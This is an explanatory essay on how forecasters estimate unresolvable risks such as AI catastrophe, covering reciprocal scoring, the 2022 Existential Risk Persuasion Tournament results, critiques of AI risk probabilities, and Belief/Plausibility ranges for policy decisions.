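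In the second experiment, Karger and colleagues used the method on questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. An estimate for a policy that nobody adopted can't be checked against the actual number of deaths.

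The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would be perfect agreement). They thought the most effective option was a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent over 40,000 deaths that year. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

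Some later research fits the forecasters' ranking. A study of European regions found that banning only large gatherings did little, and the forecasters had ranked such a ban second from last. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order described in their study was stricter than most real ones. This could be true, but the same explanation is available whenever two studies define a policy differently.

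### When both teams make the same mistake

The forecasters also estimated how many people would die without any new policy, and these estimates can be compared with actual deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

If the other team's median was also 280,000, a forecaster who knew the right number for 2020 would have missed her target by 99,000 and lost money by reporting the truth. A forecaster who gave the same wrong answer as the others, 280,000, would have got a perfect score.

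The same thing can happen with Maria's question. Suppose the evidence, properly understood, supports a 60% chance of catastrophe, but both teams have overlooked something and the other team's median is 14%. Maria's forecast of 10% scores 0.0016, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.2116, about 130 times worse.

The general model fails here because it assumes that everyone's evidence is centred on the truth. Forecasters on both teams read many of the same epidemiological models and news reports. If those sources were too optimistic, reading more of them would have brought the forecasts closer together without correcting the error. A larger prize could even make people more confident in the same wrong number.

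Agreement between the teams is therefore weak evidence that they are right, although it rules out some kinds of carelessness. The ranking of policies may be more accurate than the totals. If every forecast were about a quarter too low, the policies would still be in the right order.

Under the economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, people in the minority can come out ahead, which they can't when the target is the other team's median. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a group say yes to a question, and everyone had predicted 20%. A "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Prelec also rewards accurate predictions. He showed that people do best by answering honestly if everyone else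 is honest, the group is large, and its members started with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. But the method is designed to find out what people really think, and they could all be wrong.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores for predicting other forecasters' answers a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily. They suggest asking forecasters two questions at a time, one about an event that will resolve in some years and one about what the other team expects. Forecasters get feedback on the second question within days. When the first resolves, researchers can check whether the forecasters who predicted the other team well also predicted the event well. This test is sensible for questions that resolve by 2030 or 2040, but researchers would still have to assume that the two skills are connected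 for questions that resolve in 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. The organisers could reward accuracy directly on short-run questions. For years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the organisers scored them on how well they predicted the others' forecasts.

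According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives separate figures for the 20% of each group who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts.

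| By 2100 | All super-forecasters | Best fifth of super-forecasters | All AI experts | Best fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

In both groups, the people who best predicted what others would say were less worried than their colleagues. If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting the future, this is a reason to prefer the lower numbers. But the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that they scored higher overall because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts.

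Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Anyone who did this while holding an unusually high estimate would get a poor reciprocal score, whether or not the estimate was right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

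Hardly anyone changed their mind in four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassment is distant, and note that the most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same pattern would also appear if the two sides had different theories about what very powerful AI will do. Some participants blamed the format. One said that he had never had a good conversation in a comment thread of this kind, and another said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

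### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
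|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would have been wrong about all of them. They therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by less than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give. They are still the clearest evidence we have on which group better understood the pace of AI.

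The experts lost their advantage on climate technology, which both groups expected to improve faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

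The institute then checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short run had forecast higher or lower long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In these results, the people with the best records on short-run forecasts held a wide range of views about the long-run risk. Many people hoped to settle the long-run question by trusting such forecasters, but doing so doesn't tell us which view to adopt.

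Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions. A real connection would be hard to detect with only 38 questions and participants who differed little in accuracy. The questions may also have tested the wrong thing. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A person could build a good record on such questions by assuming that the world will go on much as before, which is what the two sides disagree about in the case of AI.

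The superforecasters were too sceptical about progress, but raising their estimates of the risk to correct for this would probably still leave those estimates well below the experts'. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The two groups seem to disagree about what powerful AI will do as well as when it will arrive.

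One reader of the tournament's announcement noticed that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had both done very well in a blogger's annual forecasting contests, gave higher estimates of the risk from AI than the average superforecaster. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and that he might have noticed it because he shared their view.

The next set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

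### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, an essay that considers three ways of estimating a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no similar species has built a superintelligence. The second is to calculate from known laws, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path, but nobody has such laws for AI and society. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason why a government should restrict what people do because of a number that forecasters can't justify.

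They also argued that a good forecasting record doesn't help, because we can't measure anyone's skill at judging very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely events a 1% chance when the real chance is 0.1%. Even if 1% were correct, there would be a 37% chance that none of the events happened. If none happens, that favours 0.1% over 1% by only about 2.5 to 1, although the forecaster has overestimated the risk tenfold.

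A survey connected with the tournament gives their argument some support. When the researchers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect surprised him and his colleagues, but he expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities or already had views about the risk. Even a tenfold reduction would matter, because it would turn an expert's 3% into 0.3%, which is below the superforecasters' median.

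Defenders of numerical forecasts can reply that a government that does nothing about a risk is acting as though the risk were too small to justify action, whether or not it writes down a probability. They can also say that words like "unlikely" are no more reliable than numbers and hide disagreements, because one official may mean 20% by "unlikely" and another 0.1%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock answered a similar objection two years before the essay appeared. They accepted that long-range accuracy might fall quickly to chance, but thought forecasters could still be useful by revising their estimates as events unfold and guiding small policy changes. They argued that even if forecasters could predict only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive. But that conclusion depends on an estimate of how large the danger is, so it won't persuade someone who distrusts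 such estimates.

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on the decision it informs. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. The superforecasters and the experts both gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Someone deciding where to spend that $10,000 wouldn't need to know which group was right, though someone deciding whether to ban a technology might.

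Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, because they also favoured policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates. Their objection is strongest against policies that would be justified if the risk were 3% but not if it were 0.38%, since nobody has shown that anyone can tell those two risks apart.

### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also hides how much evidence there is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes a way to report this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

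Lohn asks us to imagine a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. At most four sides can have a star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, we might say 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

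An expert judging the risk of an AI catastrophe would divide her judgement into three parts that add up to 1: the weight of the evidence for a catastrophe, the weight of the evidence against it, and the part she leaves uncommitted because she doesn't know. Suppose she assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The Belief in a catastrophe is 0.2, and its Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it, or 0.7. She would report a range from 0.2 to 0.7.

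Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it, leaving out the uncommitted part. An expert with 0.25 for and 0.75 against gets 25%, and so does one with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 uncommitted. The first thinks she knows nearly everything relevant, while the second thinks she knows almost nothing. Another 0.001 of evidence against would lower the second expert's probability to 20% but hardly change the first's.

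Lohn also shows that it is mathematically possible that the two groups in the 2023 collaboration had the same Belief in a catastrophe, even though he gives their probabilities as 0.1% and 25%. They would then have disagreed only about how strong the case against a catastrophe was and how much they didn't know. But he infers from their arguments that the concerned group would probably have had the higher Belief.

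He suggests that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are useful even to an official who never does the calculations, because an expert who answers them has to explain where her number came from.

#### Combining two experts

When experts disagree, the result can depend on the rule used to combine their forecasts. Suppose one expert assigns 0.15 to a catastrophe and another assigns 0.20, and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the part where they contradict each other and scales up what is left, giving a Belief and a Plausibility of about 0.04. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, giving a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. If both experts had instead left the rest uncommitted, either rule would give a Belief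 of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, both rules count those articles twice, and Lohn recommends a different method that is closer to averaging. The choice of method matters for AI risk because experts on it have read many of the same articles. Lohn acknowledges that no method is always best and that some can give paradoxical results.

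An expert's Belief is also no easier to check than her probability. Lohn describes both as attempts to quantify the unknowable, and says Belief and Plausibility might turn out to be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Ranges are hard to score too, because an expert who always reports a range from 0 to 1 will never be wrong. Anyone grading them would have to penalise wide ranges and decide by how much.

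#### What to do with 0.2 to 0.7

Suppose an AI failure would cause $100 billion of damage, and an official can buy a precaution that would certainly prevent it. If we care only about expected cost, the precaution is worth buying when the probability of the failure is greater than the price divided by $100 billion. An expert has reported a range of 0.2 to 0.7 for this probability, and we'll assume for now that the range contains it.

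| Price of the precaution | Worth buying if the probability is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1 | Buy it |
| $50 billion | 0.5 | The range doesn't settle it |
| $80 billion | 0.8 | Don't buy it |

The official can decide at $10 billion or $80 billion without a more precise probability, but at $50 billion she needs a principle that the range doesn't provide. A cautious official might act as though the probability were 0.7, while one who thinks governments should act only on positive evidence might use 0.2.

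Nothing in the evidence favours the middle of the range, 0.45, which she would get by splitting the uncommitted half equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. Lohn's formula leaves that half out and gives 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

She can see from the range that half of the expert's judgement is uncommitted, so research might help. But she can't calculate how much to pay for the research without knowing how likely each possible finding is, and the expert hasn't said. She also can't always rank two dangers. If another risk has a range of 0.3 to 0.5, either one could be more probable.

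The probability may also lie outside the range. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may not be limits on the probability when they come from combining the judgments of experts who contradict each other. The official should therefore ask how the range was produced before she relies on its ends.

Ranges are least helpful when the possible loss is human extinction and almost all the judgement is uncommitted. The Plausibility of extinction is then close to 1, and Lohn thinks such a number might motivate more aggressive policies. But with so little evidence either way, extinction caused by a ban on advanced AI would be almost as plausible, for example because people would then lack the means to stop an engineered pandemic. An official who acted on Plausibility alone would have almost as much reason to reject a ban as to impose one.
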